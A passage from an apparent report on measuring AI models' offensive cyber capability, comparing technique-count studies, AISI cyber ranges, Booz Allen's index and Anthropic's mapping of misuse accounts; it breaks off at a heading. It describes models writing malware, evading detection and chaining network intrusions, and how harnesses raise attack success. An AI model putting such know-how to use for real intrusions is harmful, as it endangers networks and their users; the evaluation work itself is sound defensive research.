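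Across all 20 runs, the number of techniques correlates fairly strongly with the number of machines taken (0.75, calculated from the published results). Much of this correlation comes from the difference between the two networks. Within the office network it is 0.40, which could easily be chance with only ten runs. The two APT29 runs show the opposite pattern. The agent took six machines with 16 techniques against the weaker defender, and three with 31 against the stronger one. An intruder who keeps getting blocked has to try more techniques, so a high count can be a sign of difficulty.

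The count also includes techniques that achieved nothing. In the last run in the table, the agent guessed more than 50,000 passwords without finding a valid one, but password guessing still counts as one of its three techniques.

The study reports some of its results inconsistently. The text gives a range of 3 to 17 techniques for the military runs, but the results go up to 24. The researchers also count all ten office runs as compromises, although their rule requires control of the domain or at least three machines. The Sandworm run that took over two machines meets neither condition.

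### When a step counts as a success

Counting only the steps that worked would remove the failed password guesses, but it requires a definition of "worked". Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a loose one in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Their system turns a written report of a real break-in into an attack that Caldera can run. A language model extracts the attacker's goals from the report and writes a command for each step, and Caldera runs the commands in order. When a command fails, the model reads the error message and rewrites the command, up to three times.

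The researchers ran each of four models five times on each of 11 reports from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, for 220 runs in total. The test network had up to three Windows machines, but five of the reports needed only one. The researchers switched off the security software because they wanted to test the quality of the generated attacks, not their ability to evade defences.

A step succeeds if its command executes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which matched the reports best, wrote about 27 steps per attack. On average, 70% of them ran at the first attempt and 84% after repairs. Its precision was 74% and its recall 52%, measured against the techniques named in the reports.

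Choi and colleagues also state that the attacks from all 11 reports achieved their final goals, which were usually to send data out of the network. They count a goal as achieved if the model generated a step with the goal's tactic and technique and that step ran, whether or not the earlier steps found the data. One of the 11 attacks met this definition even though, on average, only 69% of its steps ran.

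The instructions to the model make success even easier. The model receives a description of the network, which in the published example includes a working password and the location of the files to steal. When it repairs a step, it is told that each step runs independently and can't share variables with the others. If a real command is impossible, it may write a stand-in, such as a command that only prints text. A stand-in would count as a successful step, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

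The steps weren't fully independent in practice. In one attack, an early failure caused every later step that relied on it to fail, which lowered the success rate. But the rate still weights every step equally, and a short attack can score higher than a complete one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 88%, but its attacks were about half as long as Claude's and matched the reports less closely than those of the other three models.

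The repairs also account for much of the result. On ten reports from an earlier system, AURORA, only 33% of the new system's steps ran at first, rising to 65% after repairs. AURORA, which picks from a library of commands already known to work, reached 61%. The new system produces an attack in about three minutes for $0.35, which makes it useful to defenders who want fresh test material, but its success rate is much less useful for judging whether the model could navigate an unfamiliar network on its own.

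### More techniques, no more skill

Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2026), in *Bounty Hunter*, want an automated attacker to cover many techniques, but also to pursue a goal without help, behave more or less stealthily on request, and take a different route each time. The varied routes are for training, since defenders would easily recognise an attack they had already seen in an exercise. Bounty Hunter is the Caldera planner that took over a network using abilities from MITRE's APT29 plan. It is an algorithm, not a language model, and calculates which available action is most likely to lead to its goal. It can also add a random element to the choice.

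The researchers repeated the APT29 attack 1,000 times with this random element, then another 1,000 times with a larger reward for reaching the goal. The network had two workstations and a domain controller, with antivirus software disabled.

| | Standard reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Different sequences in 1,000 runs | 999 | 628 |
| Average number of actions | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| Shortest sequence | 4 | 4 |
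| Longest sequence | 57 | 12 |

Most of the variety comes from actions the attack didn't need. Reaching the goal takes four actions. Two of them can swap places and one has an alternative version, so only four sequences reach the goal without extra actions. The planner with the standard reward used three times as many actions to reach the same goal. Counting techniques would probably rank it as the more capable attacker.

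Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues state that Bounty Hunter emulates techniques from all 15 tactics, but their main demonstration used about ten actions. The breadth comes mostly from Caldera's library of more than 1,700 actions, which are available to the planner, though it can't necessarily use them all.

*MalGEN* (Saha and Shukla, 2025) tested how well eight small coding models could write malware. Anyone can download the models, which have between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Each model tried to write a Windows program and a Linux program for each of 120 malicious behaviours, such as collecting information about a system and sending it out. The harness split the work into planning, coding, assembly and packaging. The 1,920 attempts produced 977 programs that the researchers could run in isolated test environments.

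DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the smallest model, was one of the two with the widest coverage. Its programs showed close to 40 distinct techniques between them, about the same as those of its 6.7-billion-parameter sibling. Other measures put different models first:

| Model | Attempts that produced a program | Technique coverage | Programs with six or more tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 52% | Among the widest | About 20% |
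| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81% | Narrower | Below 20% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 35% | Limited | Over 25% |

Qwen would be the better choice for working programs, but CodeLlama might suit someone who wanted each program to span many stages of an attack, despite its many failures.

The smallest model probably did well because coverage pools all of a model's programs. A technique counts if it appears in just one of 125 programs, even if the model couldn't produce it on request. Inconsistency can therefore raise coverage, and the number of techniques per program varied more for the DeepSeek models than for most others. The harness also helped, since only 32% of the 1.3B model's attempts produced a program when it had to do everything in one go.

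Some of the techniques may not reflect malicious skill. Looking up system information, listing files and obfuscation were among the most common. Ordinary software does the first two, and packing a script into a standalone program can look like obfuscation to an analysis tool. Every program showed at least three tactics, which would make sense if packaging contributed to the score. The coverage score also did not depend on whether a program did what its description asked. The test environments had no outside servers, so the programs seldom showed the techniques for contacting a control server or sending data out.

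### Tasks in a fixed order

*Autonomous Adversary* scores agents on the tasks they complete as they move through a network. Researchers at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor built a practice office network and wrote two scenarios, one with nine tasks and one with ten. In both, the agent starts with a foothold on one machine and has to read a protected file on another. Each task has a description of the evidence that would prove it complete, such as a new connection running under an administrator's name. A second instance of the same model judges each task and gives credit only if it sees that evidence.

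Five models worked in three ways. In the first, they followed an expert's plan, and in the second, they wrote their own list of tasks. In the third, they also had to explore the network without outside guidance. The results for the nine-task scenario are the best of several runs, so a typical run would do worse.

| Model | Expert's plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
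| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | No result |

Only the scores for the expert's plan are directly comparable, because in the other two columns each model wrote its own task list and so determined how many tasks it was scored on. When working from their own plans, Gemini completed 56% of its tasks and Sonnet 50%, but Gemini's list was less than half as long as Sonnet's. In the ten-task scenario, no model completed more than six tasks from the expert's plan.

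Two of the runs show how much the outcome depends on which tasks an agent fails. Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks. It never found the administrator's password, but it read the protected file by another route. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 on its own, scoring 80%, but it failed to obtain privileged credentials or get into the final target, and it did not reach the objective.

This design is also stricter about failed attempts than a list of observed techniques. Some agents failed to obtain a password and carried on as if they had it. One tried an old password on a new machine, where it didn't work. A log of techniques might count that login attempt, but *Autonomous Adversary* gives no credit until the agent logs in successfully.

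The strictness depends on the judge. The researchers checked every verdict by hand for the runs that followed the expert's plan, and the verdicts matched the intended criteria. They describe no such check for the other runs, in which the model also wrote the success criteria. They found that the judge could reject real successes and accept weak evidence.

### Who assigns the labels

The other four studies depend on someone, or something, matching actions to ATT&CK techniques.

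| Study | What it counts | Where the technique labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Balassone and colleagues | Techniques in the logs, and machines taken | A model reads the logs, then a person reviews its labels |
| Choi and colleagues | Steps that run, and their match with a report | The model that writes the command |
| Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues | Goals reached, and variety of routes | The library, which fixes them before the run |
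| Saha and Shukla | Distinct techniques in a model's programs | Malware analysis reports |
| *Autonomous Adversary* | Tasks completed | None needed for the score, as a model judges each task |

Labels fixed in advance are the most consistent because the same action always gets the same label. However, they can't vary with context, even though the same command can serve different purposes.

Choi and colleagues' labels are the least independent, because the model decides which technique its own command represents. The validity check confirms only that the technique number exists in ATT&CK, and about 5% of the steps failed it. The precision and recall figures are based on comparing the model's labels with the report's, so a command with the right label but the wrong effect would still match. The labeling can also make a model look worse than it is, because each step gets exactly one label. When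 a single command both created a service and started it, the second technique went uncounted.

People don't always agree on labels either. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) measured agreement between human annotators of threat reports at 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also cites a finding that a third of models' labelling errors confuse two techniques under the same tactic. These errors hardly change a count of tactics, but they make comparisons of techniques unreliable.

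Models have been labelling attacks for some years. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decoy computers that record intruders, reports that GPT-4 labelled techniques in such records with 72% accuracy, while a smaller specialised model exceeded 90% on the easier job of labelling tactics. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) gave three models reports of how malware behaved in a test environment. Compared with the correct labels, the models' labels scored 0.71 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The errors came from misinterpreting the evidence rather than from a lack of knowledge about the techniques. The models asserted some techniques that the reports didn't support, and all three failed to label masquerading, in which malware disguises itself as something legitimate, in any of the 21 reports that showed it.

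*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) found that sub-techniques are more ambiguous than techniques because telling them apart takes more specific clues. Balassone and colleagues count sub-techniques separately, so this ambiguity affects their totals.

A technique count can be correct even when some of the labels behind it are wrong. Suppose an agent used 30 techniques, and a model labels them with a precision and recall of 0.71. The model lists 30 techniques, of which about 21 are right. The other nine are techniques the agent didn't use, and the list omits nine that it did use.

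A comparison with a group's profile is more sensitive to labelling errors. An agent's logs record its commands in full, which should make labelling easier, but they may also contain the agent's own account of what it is doing, which can be wrong. The human review in *Synthetic APTs* presumably caught some errors, though the paper doesn't report how many labels the reviewer changed. With about 40 techniques per group, nine wrong labels could account for most of the gap between 55% precision for Lazarus and 80% for APT29.

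## Cyber ranges scored by progress along an attack chain

Testers can avoid most disputes over labels by fixing the steps of an attack in advance and recording how far an agent gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this with its cyber ranges. The steps form a chain, so an agent generally needs what it gained in earlier steps to reach later ones.

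### The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The Decoder reports that the agent starts with no credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move through the network and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the steps lead through nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network.

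For each model, AISI publishes the average number of steps completed and the number of runs in which the model completed all 32. The average can show progress long before any model can finish, but only the number of finished runs shows that an agent can carry out the whole attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Most of the six-step lead came from the three runs Mythos finished. They account for 96 of the about 220 steps it completed in total, so its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average.

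OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Its initial result was 2 of 10 attempts, but the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

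If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing a run, the number they finished out of ten would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

### Where an agent stalls

A list of observed techniques can give an agent credit for actions that did not advance the attack, while a step count gives no credit for skills the agent never has a chance to use. The first version of Mythos failed to complete Cooling Tower, but the AI Security Institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Mythos had got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the equipment.

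GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The AI Security Institute notes that a model's progress through the range doesn't show why it stalled. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

ATT&CK labels could help a reader tell these explanations apart. If step 12 required a technique that GLM-5.2 had performed reliably in shorter tests, poor planning would be the more likely cause. But AISI doesn't appear to have mapped the 32 steps to ATT&CK. Without that mapping, a reader can't convert results into technique coverage even when a model finishes the whole range, because a step may involve several techniques or use the same technique as another step. Such a mapping is feasible, since *SecRespond*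 (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate a break-in after it has happened, attaches ATT&CK technique numbers to its attack chains.

AISI also tests skills separately. It reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at its six longest separate tasks, which take experts an estimated eight hours or more. Yet even the newer version failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts. The length of the range and the need to connect skills may each explain part of the difference, but these results don't show how much each contributes.

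### How long the agent may try

An agent can also stop because it reaches its token limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and Mythos was still making progress at that limit. In its separate tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million, which keeps scores comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined this effect across seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones. They found that larger compute budgets often raised scores substantially and that newer models made better use of them. A model may therefore score low at a small budget only because it ran out of compute. They recommend publishing results as a curve of performance against computing power used, and comparing models at the same budget.

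The score depends on other choices besides the budget. McFadyen and colleagues also used a harness that replaced the earlier part of a long session with a summary written by the model. Without some such method, an agent would exceed its context window long before reaching 100 million tokens. On the cyber tests, the agent was told whether it had completed the task but received no hints about partial progress. These choices were the same for every model, so the scores can be compared fairly, but they do not show the most that any one model could do.

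Long runs are not very expensive. The AI Security Institute put a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. A low completion rate matters less to someone who can afford several attempts. An agent that finishes three times in ten has about a 66% chance of finishing at least once in three independent attempts, assuming nobody notices the failures and closes the way in.

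### A network with nobody watching

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. An agent can keep guessing passwords indefinitely without anyone locking the account or disconnecting the machine. For this reason, the AI Security Institute limited its conclusion about Mythos to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already gained access to.

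The AI Security Institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

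Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer of the two successful models was also much faster and cheaper.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Some news coverage compared the two periods, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that one is the time taken to build a test and the other is the time taken to pass it. The relevant comparison would be with the time a skilled human attacker needed.

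A model that solved the range only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so the perfect record leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. Even so, the change since April is large. The first version of Mythos failed seven times in ten on a network with a planted route, while both Astra models had to find their own way into a better-protected network.

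AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, so there was no fixed list of steps to count, and the main result is whether the agent solved the range. The agents also went beyond familiar methods by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. An ATT&CK-based score would capture this poorly, because an original method that fell under a broad existing technique would count the same as a routine one.

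Several features made the range easier than a real target. Thesis9 reports that automated security controls were in place but no security team was responding. The results therefore don't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also gave an intruder less to search. AISI tested the models without their usual cyber safeguards, so the public using GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't get the same help.

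A setup error also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately. Until then, Zero Energy is better evidence that the models can move through a protected network than that they can break into one. AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability.

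### The same two models on single skills

Irregular, the testing company behind CyScenarioBench, also tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses separate suites to test single skills and whole operations. The Atomic Challenges are 22 self-contained tasks in three fields. CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios in which the agent must plan an operation, adapt and recover from failures. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges against real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. The table shows average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierCyber percentages are calculated from the numbers of challenges solved, 34 and 86.

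| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Real products (FrontierCyber) | 15% | 38% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are six percentage points apart on single network tasks, but GPT-6 Astra succeeds more than twice as often on the multi-stage scenarios, a larger gap than the single-task results would suggest. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

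The network tasks were too easy to show much improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum. The scenarios may also contain steps that are harder than the single tasks, so the drop from 94% to 27% may not be due to chaining alone. Average success also measures reliability. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so on most of them it could complete the chain but often didn't.

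GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill was evasion, where it barely improved on the older model. It solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once, and both unsolved tasks must have involved evasion, because it had a perfect score in the other two fields. AISI's ranges also leave evasion largely untested, since an agent that sets off alarms half the time can still have a perfect record on a network where nobody responds to them. Irregular, which ran its tests with OpenAI, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

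### Booz Allen's seven stages

The Cyber Weapon Index, which the consultancy Booz Allen launched in September 2026, also scores progress along a chain. Half of a model's score is for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software without the source code. The other half, the Kill Chain Attainment Score, depends on how many of seven stages the model completes in a network built around Active Directory. The stages, in order, are surveying the network, getting in, securing a foothold, obtaining credentials, raising permissions, moving to other machines and reaching the objective, which is usually administrative control of the whole network.

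Except for the foothold and the objective, the stages have the same names as ATT&CK tactics. The index puts them in a fixed order, which ATT&CK does not, and leaves out tactics such as Collection and Exfiltration, so a model can reach the final stage without stealing any data. The testers run each model with and without an employee's stolen credentials, repeating each condition to allow for variation. They score what the network's logs and sensors recorded and ignore the model's own account of what it did. This avoids relying on a model to label its own actions, as some of the studies that count executed techniques do.

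Of the first 18 models, only Claude Mythos completed the attack in both conditions. With the stolen credentials, it took administrative control on every attempt. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also broke in without them, which no other model did. The other models reached different points along the chain. Booz Allen reports that four models reached full control of the domain, presumably with the credentials supplied. Another four got as far as lateral movement, two got through credential access, and only one failed to enter the network.

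This is more useful to a defender than a single pass or fail. For a company whose staff often lose passwords to phishing, the results with stolen credentials matter most. The overall index is harder to interpret because it averages two abilities. Mythos scored 74 for finding vulnerabilities and 86 for the attack, which gives 80. A model with the two scores reversed would have the same index but less progress through the network.

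The October update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control in every attempt in both conditions. Yet the highest attack score by any American model was 86. If the maximum is 100, reaching the objective every time doesn't guarantee a full score. A score of 86 would fit an attacker that completed six of seven stages and skipped one it didn't need, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

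By October, the index covered 30 models, and three had reached what Booz Allen calls "autonomous frontier capability". The best attack score by a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70. The model that scored 70, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on a user's own computer, outside any provider's control. Some other models, such as Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, refused to attack without special authorisation from their providers, so a model can get a low attack score because it refused, whatever its ability.

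Booz Allen gave each model control of an attacking machine but no extra software, to measure what the model could do alone. Constantin reports that when Booz Allen then added an inexpensive harness to a model that had ranked 15th, that model matched the leader. An attacker could add a harness too, so a low rank doesn't mean a model is safe to ignore, though one result doesn't show that every low-ranked model would improve as much. Booz Allen concludes that the unit of risk is increasingly the whole system, meaning the model with its harness, its tools and its freedom to act.

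The firm sells cyber services, so alarming results would help its business, and in its report it urges the United States to invest faster in AI for both attack and defence. The firm's use of network logs makes the scores more credible, but outside researchers would need to repeat the harness experiment to show how general the effect is.

### Incalmo: one model with and without a new layer

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, examined the effect of a harness in much more detail. The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and had Claude Sonnet 4 attack them in two ways. When the model wrote its own commands, guided by instructions that the researchers had prepared with an expert, it succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. When it used Incalmo, the layer that turns a model's general instructions into specific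 commands, it succeeded in 37.

The researchers used a generous standard, counting a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one important machine or set of data in at least one of five attempts. With Incalmo, the agent obtained every important target in only 9 of the 40 networks, even after combining all five attempts. But it was fairly consistent, succeeding in all five attempts in 28 networks.

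Singer and colleagues examined the errors the model made when it wrote its own commands. In the networks they studied closely, between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the goal. It also made mistakes in relevant tasks, lost control of machines it had broken into, and filled its memory with output that was no longer useful. An early error could end the attack, because a model that failed to enter one machine never discovered the weaknesses behind it.

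Incalmo addresses each of these problems. The model chooses from five broad tasks modelled on ATT&CK and the kill chain: scanning, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, finding information and sending data out. Ordinary programs, written in advance by the researchers, then carry out the task. Other components maintain connections to compromised machines, keep an organised record of what the agent has learned, and suggest possible routes to a target.

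The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using ten of the networks and ten different models.

| Version | Networks in which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Complete Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Without access to the record and suggested routes | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Without the five broad tasks | 0 of 10 with every model |

In the last version, the model could still choose from 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or using a particular known flaw. These mirrored the actions that Incalmo's own programs used to carry out the five broad tasks, so a list of the techniques available to the agent would barely have changed. The agent also still had the record of the network and the suggested routes, but its success fell to nothing. This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent can have the techniques without being able to chain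 them.

Singer and colleagues also tested MITRE's Caldera, which has a library of more than 1,000 actions. It was largely unable to complete the attacks and often targeted the attacker's own machine. Bounty Hunter did much better with Caldera's library, taking over a small network. A large library can be useful, but it needs a planner that can choose well from it.

In another experiment, the researchers tested how much Incalmo's ready-made programs contributed by replacing them with agents run by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model failed in all three networks they tried when it took over all five tasks, but succeeded in all three when it took over only the task of moving between machines. The researchers had limited each agent to ten interactions per task to save money, so a larger allowance might have changed the result.

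The model still had to decide what to do next, and it sometimes chose badly. In some runs it stopped after obtaining one target, although it could have asked for further routes. The three networks it failed on required scans from both inside and outside, and it did not seem to account for the fact that the two could reveal different things. Like AISI's ranges, the study is limited by having nobody defending the networks. The attacks used only known flaws, so Incalmo, unlike the Astra models, did not have to invent a new method.

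### What stronger models no longer need

In the Incalmo study, the Incalmo layer mattered more than model size. On a network that imitated the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit reporting company, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied all the databases, while the larger Sonnet 4 without it copied only one file. Taken alone, this suggests that chaining attack steps depends mainly on the harness.

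In 2026, however, Mythos and Opus 5 completed Booz Allen's attack with no added harness, and AISI describes its own test harness as simple. The newest models seem able to do much of what Singer and colleagues had to build. They can keep track of what they have found, drop a route that leads nowhere and write a tool when they lack one. A harness and a strong model can therefore partly replace each other. An attacker with an older model may reach the same goal by adding software, as happened with the 15th-ranked model in Booz Allen's test.

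This makes it hard to interpret a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9. A harness like Incalmo might also have helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved the range with such help, an attacker could close part of the gap between it and GPT-6 Astra without waiting for a better model.

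## Anthropic's mapping of 832 misuse accounts to ATT&CK

Cyber ranges test what an agent can do in a purpose-built network. AI developers can also see some of what attackers ask their models to do against real targets. Guru and colleagues used ATT&CK to sort this misuse of Anthropic's models from March 2025 to March 2026, and checked whether the accounts that used the most techniques were also the most worrying.

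### From a banned account to a list of techniques

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team's investigations, and banned them for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The researchers produced a summary of the activity on each of the 832 accounts and matched the attacker behaviour in it to version 18 of ATT&CK. For example, if a user had built a program to steal files and then disguised it from antivirus software, the account would get one entry for developing malware and another for obfuscation.

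The mapping produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques. That averages just under 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so the mapping probably counts each technique once per account, however often the account used it.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) used it to write malware and about 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

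MITRE's later split of Defense Evasion would change many of these profiles. About 65% of accounts used obfuscation and 55% used Claude to disable or get around security tools, so at least a fifth must have done both. These behaviors now fall under separate tactics, so recounting the same data would add one tactic to each of those accounts' totals.

The counts also describe what people did with a model, not what the model can do alone. If an intruder asked Claude for malware and then moved through the victim's network by hand, the counts would include only the malware. A short list of techniques could come from a beginner or from an expert who needed help with one task. Many of the account holders may never have broken into anything, since an account can be listed for malware that was never used.

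### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score, by adding three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the user's malicious intent is, their technical skill, intelligence about them, and their efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
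| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential consequences of the model's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the model, not to weaknesses in the victim's network. Tools that let Claude act automatically, such as the coding agent Claude Code, get more points than an ordinary chat window.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that misuse would still receive a score when one part is missing. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent builds working malware, but investigators find no victim. With 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, the account scores 60. Multiplying them would give zero, and the account would drop off the list before anyone could stop the attack.

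This makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but it also makes a high score weak evidence that an intrusion worked.

The score depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement. Claude grades each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, while Anthropic's classifiers and investigators assess the impact. Guru and colleagues tested the effect of the skill grades by removing them from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order). This suggests that the ranking depends little on the skill grades, but it doesn't test the other components or the decision to split the points 35, 35 and 30.

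### What a correlation of 0.27 means

Squaring the weak correlation of 0.27 between an account's technique count and its risk score gives the share of the variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, that a straight-line relationship accounts for:

$$r^2 = 0.27^2 \approx 0.07$$

So differences in technique count account for about 7% of the variance in risk. Guessing an account's score from its technique count gives a typical error only about 4% smaller than guessing the average every time. With 832 accounts, a correlation of this size is very unlikely to be chance, so accounts with more techniques do tend to score higher. But the tendency is too weak to predict much about any particular account.

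Technical skill correlated only slightly better with the rest of the score, at 0.28. Skill and the number of techniques used may also be less closely related now that a model can supply techniques its user doesn't know. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, so a defender who saw 16 techniques in an intrusion could conclude very little about the attacker's skill.

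The way Anthropic chose the accounts may have weakened the correlation, though. Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to map, which probably excluded many with short lists. Anthropic also had to notice an account before it could ban it. It might notice a user who tried dozens of techniques, or one who tried three and did something alarming, but miss a user who tried three without doing anything alarming. Leaving out users with few techniques and low risk would make breadth and risk look less closely related than they are among everyone who misuses Claude.

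The number of techniques does not easily explain the change in risk over time. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. They acknowledge that better detection of threats may explain some of the rise. The kind of help that users wanted did change. Account Discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a system or network) rose by 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2%, while development of capabilities such as malware fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

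### Why lateral movement stands out

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues found no technique that indicated high risk nearly as well as lateral movement did. Common activities such as phishing and evading detection were about as frequent among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest.

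An entry for lateral movement matters because it is indirect evidence of chaining. To move to a second machine, an intruder normally needs to be inside the first and to have found a password, key or flaw that opens the next. Someone who asks for help with this has therefore probably completed several earlier steps. An entry for malware is not evidence of chaining, because the person asking may not even have chosen a victim.

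Other techniques that follow a break-in were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. They included stealing passwords from a computer's memory or system files, planting web shells (which let an intruder control a web server remotely), and logging in to other machines through remote services such as SSH. The ratio for remote logins is based on fewer than a dozen accounts that used Claude for them, so it is less reliable.

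Accounts that used lateral movement may score higher partly because of how the score is constructed. The researchers score individual techniques as well as accounts, and they describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight. Someone working inside a real network is also likely to get more points for impact.

Lateral movement also wouldn't be much use for ranking the whole group, because it doesn't distinguish among the 778 accounts that never used it. Its use would correlate with risk more strongly than the technique count does only if the risk scores had a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of less than about 9.5 points, which would be a narrow spread on a scale that runs to 100. It works better for flagging accounts for review, since an account that used lateral movement deserves a closer look even if it used few techniques.

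A score that weights techniques by how much they reveal, much as Google DeepMind's researchers weighted attack stages by cost, would be better than a plain count. It would still leave out how the attacker connected the techniques, which Anthropic's researchers think made their highest-scoring case so dangerous.

### GTG-1002

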